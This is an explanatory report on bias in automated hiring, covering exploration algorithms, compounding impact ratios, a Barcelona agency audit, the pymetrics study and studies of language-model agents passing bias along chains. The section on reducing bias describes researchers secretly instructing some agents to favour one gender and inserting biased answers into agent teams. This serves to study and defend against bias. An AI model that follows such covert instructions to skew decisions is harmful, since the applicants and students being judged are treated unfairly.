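| Who chose the interviewees | Black and Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

Both algorithms also chose a larger share of women than the recruiters did. The supervised algorithm's low share of Black and Hispanic interviewees shows that updating the data is not enough. It kept learning from new interviews, but it selected candidates without accounting for what it might learn from interviewing them.

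The exploring algorithm chose a higher share of Black and Hispanic applicants because it favoured people whose characteristics were uncommon in the data, and these people were more often Black or Hispanic. It had no diversity target. When race, ethnicity and gender were removed from its inputs, it still chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did. Removing them mainly increased the share of Asian applicants and reduced the share of white ones. An employer could therefore explore without using protected traits, which would avoid some of the legal difficulty with a bonus based on group membership.

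### How the researchers handled missing outcomes

Selective labels are a problem for this study too, because nobody knows what would have happened to applicants whom recruiters rejected but an algorithm chose. Li and colleagues dealt with this in three ways.

The researchers first examined the applicants whom the company had interviewed. Those with high scores from either algorithm were much more likely to be hired than those with low scores. The researchers also modelled which applicants the recruiters tended to choose. This model's scores were almost unrelated to who was hired, with a slight negative correlation.

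That comparison could be unfair to the recruiters, who may have been good at rejecting hopeless applicants before the interview. To estimate the results for all applicants, the researchers gave more weight to interviewees whose backgrounds made an interview unlikely. If recruiters interviewed one in 20 applicants with a certain background, each of those interviewees counted as 20 applicants. The hiring rates of 32% and 27% come from this method.

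The method assumes that, among applicants who look alike in the data, the ones who got interviews were no better than the ones who didn't. This is plausible because the recruiters never met the applicants and saw little information that wasn't in the data. They did see some extra details, such as a university's name when the data gave only its rank. If recruiters used such details to pick the best people, the method would overstate how well the algorithms' choices would do.

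The company assigned applications to recruiters at random, so the researchers could compare strict recruiters with lenient ones. If recruiters could spot hidden quality, the applicants who got past the strict ones should have done better in interviews, but they did no better. Among borderline applicants, who got an interview only if they happened to have a lenient recruiter, those with high scores from the exploring algorithm were more likely to be hired, and also more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

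These checks make it likely that both algorithms would have chosen better than the recruiters did, although the exact hiring rates are less certain. Li and colleagues conclude that companies need not sacrifice quality for diversity, and the exploring algorithm did improve on the recruiters in both. But the supervised algorithm improved quality slightly more, so exploration explains the greater diversity but not the higher hiring rate. A company already using the supervised algorithm would make about five fewer hires per 100 interviews if it switched to the exploring one. It would still do better than if it added quotas for each group to the supervised algorithm, which the researchers also tried.

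The comparison may understate the long-term value of exploring. It used old records, so an algorithm could learn from an interview only if the company had held it. When the exploring algorithm chose an unusual applicant whom the recruiters had rejected, it got no new information. In live use it would learn from every interview, though the company would also have to hold some that turned out badly. As of 2024, Li and colleagues had found no reports of companies using such an algorithm for hiring.

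Some evidence suggests that exploration has lasting effects when people do the hiring. Li and colleagues cite Miller (2017), which found that temporary affirmative action policies led to persistent gains in minority representation, and Whatley (1990), which found a similar effect at companies that began hiring Black workers around the First World War. Employers that had to try workers they would otherwise have overlooked kept hiring them afterwards, as expected from the two-group example.

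Interviewing applicants is a less risky way to explore than hiring them, but the company also learns less from it. An interview takes up employees' time, but an applicant who does badly in one loses less than someone who takes a job and fails at it. Li and colleagues' algorithms learned to predict who would be hired after an interview, not who would do the job well. The researchers had performance ratings and promotion records for only a small number of hires, which gave weak evidence that the candidates the algorithms favoured also did better at work. If a company's interviewers underrate a group, interviewing more of its members will produce more labels with the same bias. The bonus for uncertainty will then shrink, and the algorithm will settle on a low score for the group with greater confidence than before.

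## What happens when several automated stages or agents act in turn?

A hiring process can fail the four-fifths rule even if every stage passes. Suppose 1,600 men and 1,600 women apply for a job, and each of four stages advances 50% of the men who reach it and 45% of the women. Every stage has an impact ratio of 0.9, above the rule's threshold of 0.8. But 100 men and only about 66 women get through all four stages, so the overall ratio is about 0.66.

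| | Applied | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | After stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,600 | 800 | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| Women | 1,600 | 720 | 324 | 146 | 66 |
| Impact ratio so far | | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The process falls below 0.8 at the third stage, but four vendors who each tested their own product would find no problem. It would be hard to say which vendor was responsible.

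Ratios multiply like this only if each is measured on the people who reach that stage. If a vendor tests its product on a general pool of applicants, the combined effect depends on how much the stages reject the same people. Two copies of the same screener, each with a ratio of 0.9, have a combined ratio of 0.9, because the second copy passes everyone the first passed. If two stages with ratios of 0.9 mark women down for unrelated reasons, such as a career gap in one and speaking style in the other, the combined ratio is closer to 0.81.

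### When a later stage makes up for an earlier one

A later stage narrows the gap if it passes the disadvantaged group at a higher rate than the others. This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and each group includes 20 strong candidates and 30 adequate ones. The first stage sets a higher threshold for women, so it passes all 50 strong or adequate men but only 35 women, 20 strong and 15 adequate, for an impact ratio of 0.70. If the interviewers then pass only strong candidates, 20 men and 20 women get through, and the gap disappears.

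The interviewers passed 40% of the men and 57% of the women they met, which closed the earlier gap between the two groups. An auditor who looked only at the interviews would calculate an impact ratio of 0.70 for men and flag that stage.

The gap closed because the interviewers set a higher standard than the first stage. If the company had wanted everyone who was at least adequate, it would have hired 50 men and 35 women. If the first stage had rejected some of the strong women, no later stage could have brought them back.

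### Barcelona's employment agency

Few researchers have followed applicants through a whole process. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) did so for Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment agency, using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. A staff member turns an employer's requirements into search terms, runs the search on a commercial platform called TalentClue, reviews the profiles it returns and sends a shortlist to the employer.

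Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.93. Shortlisting rates were less even between women and men.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
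| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men for part-time and the lowest-paid jobs, and worse for the rest. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but 14.6% of those shortlisted. In healthcare, where women were 70.7% of the matched candidates, their share rose by 4.9 percentage points at shortlisting. In 15 of 20 sectors, the agency also matched women to vacancies with lower minimum salaries than the vacancies it matched men to.

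Differences between age groups were smaller at hiring than at shortlisting, so later decisions offset some of the earlier ones. Differences by origin, however, grew. Candidates from other EU countries were shortlisted at 0.57 times the Spanish rate, but the agency forwarded them to employers at only 0.39 times the Spanish rate. If both rates are shares of all records, the ratio for the forwarding step alone was about 0.68. For candidates from outside the EU, the ratio fell from 0.63 to 0.15, but the 0.15 is doubtful because the audit gives a forwarding rate of 0.077% for a group of 242 people, and one person in that group would already be 0.4%.

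The records can't show what caused any of these gaps. They contain nothing about skills or experience, and a quarter of them lack the candidate's gender. TalentClue lets staff filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. The overall parity in hiring is also less certain than it looks, because the agency does not systematically track what employers decide after receiving a shortlist.

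The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Lower rates tend to shrink any gap measured in points. But if the two groups were about equal in size, the ratio of women's rate to men's rose from roughly 0.7 to almost 0.9, so the gap also narrowed in relative terms. The table's figures combine all five years and may describe the early years better than the later ones.

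### Language models that read one another's answers

In Barcelona, each stage affected the next by changing who was left. Language model agents in a team can also influence each other directly because they read each other's conclusions and reasons, whereas the model in the hiring game with invented groups read the results of its own earlier choices. If one agent summarises a résumé as "lacks leadership", the next may treat that as a fact about the applicant.

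A simple model helps to separate deference from amplification. Suppose each agent favours men by some amount of its own and also takes on half of the previous agent's preference:

agent's preference = its own + (½ × the previous agent's)

If each agent's own preference is 4 points, the first four agents favour men by 4, 6, 7 and 7.5 points, and later agents in a longer chain approach 8. If only the first agent has a preference, the four favour men by 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 points. Deference carries a bias forward, but the bias grows only if later agents add to it. They often will if all the agents run on the same language model, because they share its preferences.

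In *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested teams of four agents with questions from three collections designed to reveal stereotypes. Each question has two stereotyped answers and a correct one, which is that there isn't enough information to tell. The agents first answered alone. Then, for up to four rounds, they read each other's answers and justifications and could change their own. In some runs, the researchers assigned the agents to the rival social groups in the question.

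The main measure is the share of conversations in which no agent gives a stereotyped answer at the end. The table shows the results for BBQ, the stereotype test also used in the hiring-game study.

| | GPT-4.1-mini, no groups | GPT-4.1-mini, rival groups | Llama 3.1 8B, no groups | Llama 3.1 8B, rival groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 93.1% | 86.4% | 66.0% | 49.9% |
| Four cooperating | 93.1% | 84.3% | 59.6% | 40.6% |
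| Four debating | 92.8% | 77.6% | 64.1% | 43.8% |
| Four competing | 86.5% | 26.7% | 53.2% | 17.7% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that communication can amplify bias, but part of the decline may come from how teams are scored. A team fails if any of its four members gives a stereotyped answer, so it has more chances to fail than a single agent. If four agents each avoided stereotypes 86.4% of the time and never influenced one another, all four would avoid them in 56% of conversations. Competing GPT-4.1-mini agents from rival groups did so in only 26.7%, so competition clearly made things worse there. The scoring alone could explain the smaller declines.

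An employer is also unlikely to tell its screening agents to compete on behalf of different social groups. Agents that cooperate and don't represent social groups are closer to an ordinary workflow. Across the three smaller models and three sets of questions, their results ranged from 0.6 points better than a single agent's to 11.5 points worse.

The researchers also followed the agents round by round and found that most new stereotyped answers appeared, and most of the spreading happened, in the first round of discussion. In the worst case, the number of agents giving stereotyped answers more than tripled. An increase of that size can still involve few agents if few were biased to begin with, as when the number rises from 2 in 100 to 6.

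### Four agents in a chain

In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) argue that structured workflows act as echo chambers. They adapted 70 scenarios, such as who should have priority for an organ transplant, so that an agent had to choose among three people of different ages, genders and races. Each agent in a chain of four saw the question and all the earlier agents' reasoning, then gave each person a probability. An impartial agent would give each person one-third.

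The researchers measured the distance from impartiality with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. With three options, their formula reduces to:

Gini coefficient = highest probability − lowest probability

If the first agent assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, its coefficient is 0.4. If the next agent assigns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its coefficient is 0.6, which is 1.5 times the first agent's. The study measures amplification as this ratio to the first agent's coefficient.

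The preferences grew stronger along the chain for the eight models tested, which included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Giving the agents different professions or tasks didn't stop this. An agent assigned to reflect on the earlier answers weakened the preferences for some models, but they were growing again by the end of the chain. More complicated networks also amplified the preferences, and adding a neutral, factual text to the discussion could make them much stronger.

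A rising Gini coefficient shows that agents are becoming more certain, but it doesn't measure how much any one group gained or lost. If a chain came to favour a young woman more strongly in one scenario and an old man more strongly in the next, the coefficient would rise although neither group lost out overall. Li, Gao and Wang did find consistent preferences for younger people, women and Black people, so the certainty wasn't all arbitrary.

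### What makes a team reduce bias

Other work from 2026 finds that a later stage can also suppress bias. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents predict whether students would pass a course, using records of 395 mathematics students and 649 students of Portuguese. They secretly instructed some agents to favour one gender in borderline cases and measured the effect by adding two changes:

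bias = fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate + rise in the other group's

The most elaborate team had one agent that described patterns in the data, one that made the predictions and one that acted as judge. It also included an ordinary statistical model that did not take the agents' text as input. The team used the statistical model's answer if the predicting agent agreed with it, and otherwise the judge decided.

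When only one predictor received the biased instruction, adding the statistical model and the judge cut the resulting bias by 74% on average. The protection was weaker when every agent received it. The judge was then biased too, and the agents disagreed with the statistical model more often, so more cases reached the judge. In the mathematics data, when every agent was instructed to favour women, the average bias was only about 30% lower than in the simpler team under the same instructions.

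Wu, Jiang and colleagues also report that, across models, biasing all the agents together produced more bias than the sum of the effects of biasing each one separately. Their results for the mathematics students support this for only two of the five models.

| Model | Sum of the three separate effects | All three agents instructed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
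| Qwen 3.6+ | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |

The effect was large for Gemini 3, but the difference for GPT-5.4 could be due to chance. For the other three models, the combined effect was smaller than the sum.

Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, controlled the bias more tightly by replacing an agent's answer with a biased one and comparing the results with those of an unaltered run. They tested models from the Qwen and Gemma families on predictions about income, reoffending and hospital readmission. Some models adopted the inserted bias, some ignored it, and others changed their answers without following it or moved away from it. Many of these changes did not affect the final decision because the other agents outvoted those that had changed their answers.

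The two studies that compared networks had different results on which is safest. Chataigner and colleagues found that bias affected chains most and fully connected teams less. In one comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, chains of five GPT-4o-mini agents avoided stereotypes in 86.9% of conversations and fully connected teams in 81.8%. The studies' different methods may explain this. When bias enters at one point, an agent with many connections also reads several unaffected answers, which dilute the bias. But if any agent can produce a stereotype, more connections give it more ways to spread.

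Whether a team amplifies or suppresses a bias therefore depends largely on the later agents' information and preferences. The statistical model helped because it assessed the students' records without reading the biased text. A second agent that runs on the same language model and reads the first agent's summary offers much less protection, even if it is assigned the role of reviewer.

### When models write résumés and then screen them

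Applicants use language models too, so a model may influence a résumé before another model scores it. *Automating inequality?*, published in PNAS on 16 November 2026, reports an experiment on both steps. Elass (2024) had registered the plan for it in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. Six models each wrote 60 résumés for each of 98 occupations, 35,280 in total. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned the applicant's gender in the prompt. The models included GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1, and Antipov (2026) lists them in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*.

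The models described women more often than men as friendly, helpful and willing to take on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a program could still identify the assigned gender 81% of the time. Stanford (2025) described a related study in Nature in which ChatGPT portrayed women as younger and less experienced than men when it wrote their résumés from the same starting information.

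The models then scored the résumés. Across all occupations, the average gap between men and women was close to zero. But in occupations where women hold no more than 10% of the jobs, women scored about 2.7% lower than men, and where they hold more than 80%, they scored higher by about the same amount. In a simulated shortlist for the most male-dominated occupations, women's chance of selection was 4.8 percentage points lower. Antipov reports that both steps contributed, since a résumé's wording affected its score and so did changing only the stated gender.

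Carlos Carrasco Farré, a business school professor quoted in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), thinks these opposite gaps explain why earlier studies contradicted one another. They may explain part of the disagreement, since the average gap depends on which occupations a researcher samples. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) found a similar occupational pattern with 332,044 real job advertisements, but most of the mid-sized open models they tested favoured men overall, so results also depend on the choice of model.

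Asking the models to be neutral made little difference, while asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%. Giving the models detailed facts about education and experience reduced the differences in the writing but not in the scoring. Real applicants usually supply such facts, so the writing step may do less harm in practice than in the experiment. The researchers studied only English résumés for the US labour market, and no employer made the decisions.

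### Models that prefer text written by models

Screening results may also depend on whether a person or a model wrote the résumé. In controlled experiments, language models favoured résumés they had written themselves over those by people or other models, even when the quality was similar. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, found that two recruitment platforms scored generic AI-written CVs higher than CVs written by people, although the AI versions left out obvious information. The platforms also gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts, so a few comparisons could be misleading. In October 2026, The Irish Times' *What if AI prefers CVs written by AI?* reported signs of the same preference.

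This preference doesn't depend on sex, race or age, but it can still disadvantage a group that uses these tools less. Suppose an employer's model shortlists 30% of applicants who used the same model to write their résumés and 20% of equally good applicants who didn't. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B used it, the shortlisting rates are 26% and 24%, an impact ratio of 0.92. One such stage would pass the four-fifths rule, but four stages with the same ratio would bring the overall ratio down to 0.73, which fails it.

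### An agent for each side

Applicants and employers may soon both use agents to argue their case. In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, Gao and Jiang (2026) built such a process and compared it with asking a single model for a decision. They paired each of 200 job advertisements with three constructed résumés, one strong, one borderline and one weak. The candidate's agent saw only the résumé and the employer's agent saw only the advertisement, so they had to exchange evidence before a fixed set of rules decided who advanced.

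The share of applications that advanced was higher under the two-agent process than with a single model, rising from 33.3% to 39.3% with GPT-5.5 and from 34.0% to 35.5% with Claude Opus 4.7. With GPT-5.5, the two-agent process added 42 borderline applications but also removed six strong ones that the single model had passed, so it did not simply lower the standard.

The two processes still chose different people after the researchers adjusted the single model's cut-off to pass a similar number. Of the borderline applications given to GPT-5.5, the single model passed 43 in all three runs and the two agents passed 36, but only 24 were on both lists. Applications that only the two agents had chosen were also less likely to pass again. Across both models, 11 of 20 did so in three new runs, compared with 34 of the 36 that both processes had chosen.

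Gao and Jiang did not compare demographic groups, and constructed résumés can't show which process finds better workers. But if changing the process has this large an effect on who advances, an employer that adds a second agent can't rely on a bias audit of the single model.

### The person at the end

Many employers rely on a human reviewer to catch the software's mistakes, but a reviewer who sees only the recommended applicants can't catch wrongful rejections. In the first section, the customer service screener recommended 50% of men and 30% of women. If a fair reviewer then passes half of the recommended applicants from each group, the final rates are 25% and 15%, and the impact ratio is still 0.60.

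A reviewer who sees everyone can narrow the gap, but only by disagreeing with the software often. Suppose the reviewer would pass 40% of each group without the software. If the reviewer follows the software in nine cases out of ten, chosen at random, the final rates are 49% for men and 31% for women, and the ratio rises only to 0.63. If the reviewer follows it in half the cases, the ratio is 0.78, still below the four-fifths threshold.

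Experiments suggest that people often follow biased advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with advice that favoured no group, participants chose white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The advice influenced even some participants who thought it was poor. The experiment used online participants with no stake in the result, so experienced recruiters might resist more. But the doctors in the health study by Obermeyer and colleagues were dealing with real patients, and they corrected little of the algorithm's bias.

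People can also add their own prejudices. Fortune (2026) described an experiment in which two groups of reviewers read the same résumé, one under the name Emily and the other under the name James. Both groups had been told that AI helped write it. Emily's reviewers were 22% more likely to question the applicant's trustworthiness and twice as likely to doubt the applicant's competence. A woman who uses a language model to get past screening software may therefore lose some of that advantage when a person reads her résumé.

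## What do records of hiring systems in use show?

Vendors and employers rarely let outsiders see their screening decisions, so most evidence about hiring software comes from experiments. The largest exception is a study of pymetrics, the assessment-game company. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data and could require the removal of confidential information, but it could not veto the findings.

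Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. A model turned each person's play into a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended people who scored above 0.5. On average, it recommended 58% of a position's applicants, and the researchers counted the rest as rejected. They had no record of employers' final decisions, but a position drew 2,404 applications on average, too many for recruiters to read them all.

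### Learning from fifty employees

Pymetrics built its models for particular jobs. The employer asked at least 50 people who already did the job to play the games. Their results were the positive examples, and random profiles from pymetrics' database were the negative examples. The model learned which patterns of play distinguished the employees from the random profiles, so its target variable was in effect whether someone played like current staff. Job performance affected the model only through the choice of employees, whom pymetrics tried to limit to high performers.

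*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how pymetrics tried to remove bias from its models. The models never received anyone's race or gender. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on a separate set of past players, typically more than 10,000, who had stated their race and gender, with each demographic group equally represented. Its staff searched for the combination of game features that predicted best while keeping every impact ratio above 0.8. If no combination passed, they released no model. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) said it proactively removes bias from each of its algorithms.

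Wilson and colleagues audited this process in the summer of 2020. Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the auditors' university, and some Pymetrics staff co-wrote the paper. The auditors read the code and fed it manipulated data about employees, but they could not get a biased model past the test. They had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule. They also did not examine whether the games measured anything relevant to a job, or how the models treated real applicants after release.

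### One average or 772 positions

When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, every group's impact ratio was above 0.8, as in pymetrics' own earlier analysis. They then tested each position separately, because US guidelines assess adverse impact job by job. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group only if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. For significance, they calculated:

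z = (highest group's rate − this group's rate) / √(*p*(1 − *p*) × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

Here *p* is the selection rate for the two groups combined, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of applicants. A gap is significant if *z* is at least 1.96. Suppose a position has 200 white and 50 Black applicants, and the software recommends 116 and 20 of them. The rates are 58% and 40%, the impact ratio is 0.69 and *z* is 2.3, so the position counts.

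Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 2% of the time. That is fairly convincing evidence for one position, but across 772 positions chance would produce about 17 such gaps. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests, so that on average no more than about 5% of the positive results are false alarms. The table shows the number of positions with adverse impact before and after this correction, and its last row uses the corrected counts.

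| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share recommended, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Impact ratio, averaged across positions | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Adverse impact, uncorrected | 75 (8.5%) | 136 (17.6%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
| Adverse impact, corrected | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
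| Share of the group's applications that went to these positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The corrected figures show more reliably how common adverse impact was. The researchers note that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much for enforcement, because an agency can investigate a single employer.

Some accounts misstate what these percentages cover. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) applies the 10.6% to all the jobs in the dataset, but it is a share of the 772 jobs that the researchers could test. Stanford HAI gives 26% as a share of Black applicants, but it is a share of their applications. Among Black applicants, 30.7% applied to at least one position with adverse impact against them.

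Pooling results across positions can hide such a large effect. Suppose there are 400 white and 400 Black applicants, with each group spread evenly over four positions. The system recommends 58% of each group for three of the positions, but for the fourth it recommends 58% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants. The pooled rates are 58% and 51%, a Black-to-white ratio of 0.88, while the ratio for the fourth position is 0.52.

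The real gaps were similarly concentrated. If Black applicants to the 82 positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications would have passed, an average gap of 29 percentage points. Closing that gap would have raised the overall rate for Black applicants from 52.5% to about 60%, slightly above the rate for white applicants. The same change for Asian applicants would have added 29,320 recommendations.

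Adverse impact against Black applicants also varied by occupation. After correction, it appeared in 16.7% of the computing and mathematical positions tested and 3.1% of sales positions. Gender gaps were rarer, with adverse impact against women in 17 positions and against men in one. When the researchers combined race and gender, 43.8% of Black women's applications and 35.4% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against their group. These shares are higher partly because the gap between a group and the most successful group is usually larger when applicants are divided into many small groups than into a few large ones.

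An auditor who follows official advice could still miss all this. New York City's Local Law 144 provides for bias audits of hiring software, but Bommasani and colleagues note that an example in the city's guidance appears to combine data from different positions and employers.

Only 40% of applicants had reported their race, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. The researchers also excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported it. They expect both gaps to make their totals too low, which seems right for the number of people affected. But the percentages could be too high or too low, because employers that allowed the question may differ from those that didn't.

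### Passing the test and failing in use

Both the audit and the later study can be right, because they examined different people. Pymetrics tested its models on a balanced sample of past players, while each position attracted its own applicants. White applicants for a finance job, for example, might play more like the bank's staff than white players in general do. A model's ratio could then fall from 0.85 in the test to below 0.8 in use.

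The way the model was chosen may have added to the problem. A vendor that picks the best predictor among the models scoring above 0.8 may well end up with one that only just passes, and a small change in the applicants can then push its ratio below 0.8. This is an inference from how the process worked, as the study did not compare each model's test result with its later ratio.

Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, asked the researchers what caused the gaps. Sarah Bana guessed that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures how much risk players will take by having them pop balloons, and someone close to poverty may treat risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. Bana also suspected that the employees whose gameplay was used to train the models were not very diverse. The data don't describe those workforces, and Bana stressed that the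 study has no causal evidence.

### When two firms share one ranking

All 156 employers used the same vendor, so the data provide a test of algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Monoculture is common in hiring. According to Bommasani and colleagues, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from the interview vendor HireVue in May 2023.

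In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) asked whether sharing an algorithm can lower the quality of hiring even when the algorithm is better than the people it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm. The evaluators make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

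Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. Evaluators rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and an algorithm does so 60% of the time. Both sets of rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard way to describe imperfect rankings. The average value of a firm's hire is then as follows.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
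| Firm uses its own evaluator | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm gets a better hire by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it, and their hires average 61.8, although they would have averaged 62.1 if both firms had used their own evaluators. When the firms share a ranking, the one that hires second has to take the next name on the list, even if the ranking is wrong. An independent evaluator might notice an excellent candidate whom the algorithm had ranked last.

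Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen whenever two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second. Second, a firm does better when a less accurate rival chooses before it, because the rival is more likely to leave a good candidate available.

The theorem shows that such a loss is possible but does not establish its size. In the example, each firm loses only half of one per cent. If the algorithm put the best candidate first 72% of the time, both firms would gain by sharing it, averaging 66.4. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a later analysis of hiring markets with shared advice, calculated a limit on the loss in its model and concluded that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

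These results are about the quality of hires. Kleinberg and Raghavan separately mention that one algorithm could lock a particular applicant out of the whole market. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by some of the researchers who later studied pymetrics, extended the idea of monoculture from identical systems to similar ones, which can also reject the same people.

### Rejected by all ten positions

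The pymetrics data contain both kinds of monoculture. Positions at different companies shared 42 of the models, and anyone who applied to two positions with the same model received the same score twice, but few people did. More often, applicants were scored by different models that used much of the same information. Twelve of the games were common to every position, and pymetrics reused each person's results for up to 330 days. Someone who played badly one day could therefore have those results used in every application for most of a year.

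To measure the effect, Bommasani and colleagues looked for systemic rejection, meaning rejection from every position a person applied to. The rate was 10% among people who applied to four positions and 4% among those who applied to ten. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so the 4% represents about 21 people. Most of the evidence comes from people who applied to fewer positions, including 35,712 who applied to four. The 84% of applicants who applied only once could not show a pattern.

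Some people would be rejected everywhere by bad luck, so the researchers calculated how many to expect if each position decided independently. Suppose three positions reject 40%, 50% and 60% of their applicants. If a rejection at one says nothing about the others, the share of people whom all three reject is:

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12%

This is the same as sending three randomly chosen people to one position each and counting how often all three are rejected. If the rate is higher among people who apply to all three positions, say 25%, then rejection at one position predicts rejection at another. The researchers calculated the expected rate from the actual rejection rates of the positions each person chose, then averaged the results.

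The observed rate was higher than this baseline at every number of applications. As a rough comparison, with every position rejecting the average 41.8% of applicants, independent decisions would reject about 3% of people who applied to four positions from all four. A single model with a single cut-off would reject 41.8% from all four. The observed 10% is much closer to the figure for independent decisions.

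A result above the baseline does not prove that the software was at fault. Three employers with separate, accurate work tests would also reject many of the same people, because someone who lacks a skill will tend to fail all three. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well applicants could do the jobs, so they could not separate agreement about ability from a mistake that all the models shared. The reuse of game results makes some shared error likely, but the data can't show how much.

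### A comparison with 108 large employers

The researchers looked for the same pattern in hiring that did not go through a single vendor. They used about 83,000 fictitious applications from an experiment that Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran between October 2019 and April 2021, and that Gao and colleagues later repeated with language models. Across all numbers of applications per applicant, the systemic rejection rate differed from the independence baseline by no more than chance would produce (*p* = 0.69). Among the 318 constructed applicants with four applications, for example, 28.9% received only rejections, compared with the 33.3% predicted by the baseline.

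Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be distinctive to centralised algorithmic screening. The comparison supports this less than it appears to. Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing, so even recruiters who would agree strongly about real applicants had little to agree about. The résumés also didn't represent the same individuals across employers, so Bommasani and colleagues created individuals by grouping résumés with the same name and certain other details, such as membership of a political club, even if the home addresses differed.

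The experiment did not measure human judgement alone either, since some of the companies probably used screening software. It covered entry-level jobs in the United States, while the pymetrics positions went up to director level and were spread around the world. A fairer test would follow the same real applicants through employers that share a vendor and employers that don't.

The experiment is also a poor basis for deciding whether people or software discriminate more, because its result isn't comparable with the pymetrics figure. Kline and colleagues changed the names on similar résumés and found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of positions. The 10.6% figure for pymetrics comes from comparing real applicants, who may differ in many ways.

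### Applying everywhere

People rejected for every job they applied for might have chosen jobs that didn't suit them. Nobody could find out how human recruiters would have judged them for other jobs, but a model can score any applicant whose game results are on file. The researchers asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through its models and obtained results for 939 people and 495 models. No one was rejected by every model, and the least successful person was recommended by 52.

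Nobody applies to 495 jobs in different countries and professions, so the researchers ran a more realistic test. For each person, they listed the models that had assessed at least one other applicant to the same jobs. Someone who had applied for a banking job, for example, could also be scored for an insurance job if another applicant had applied for both. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. The researchers then drew random sets of models from each list and counted how often every model in a set rejected the person.

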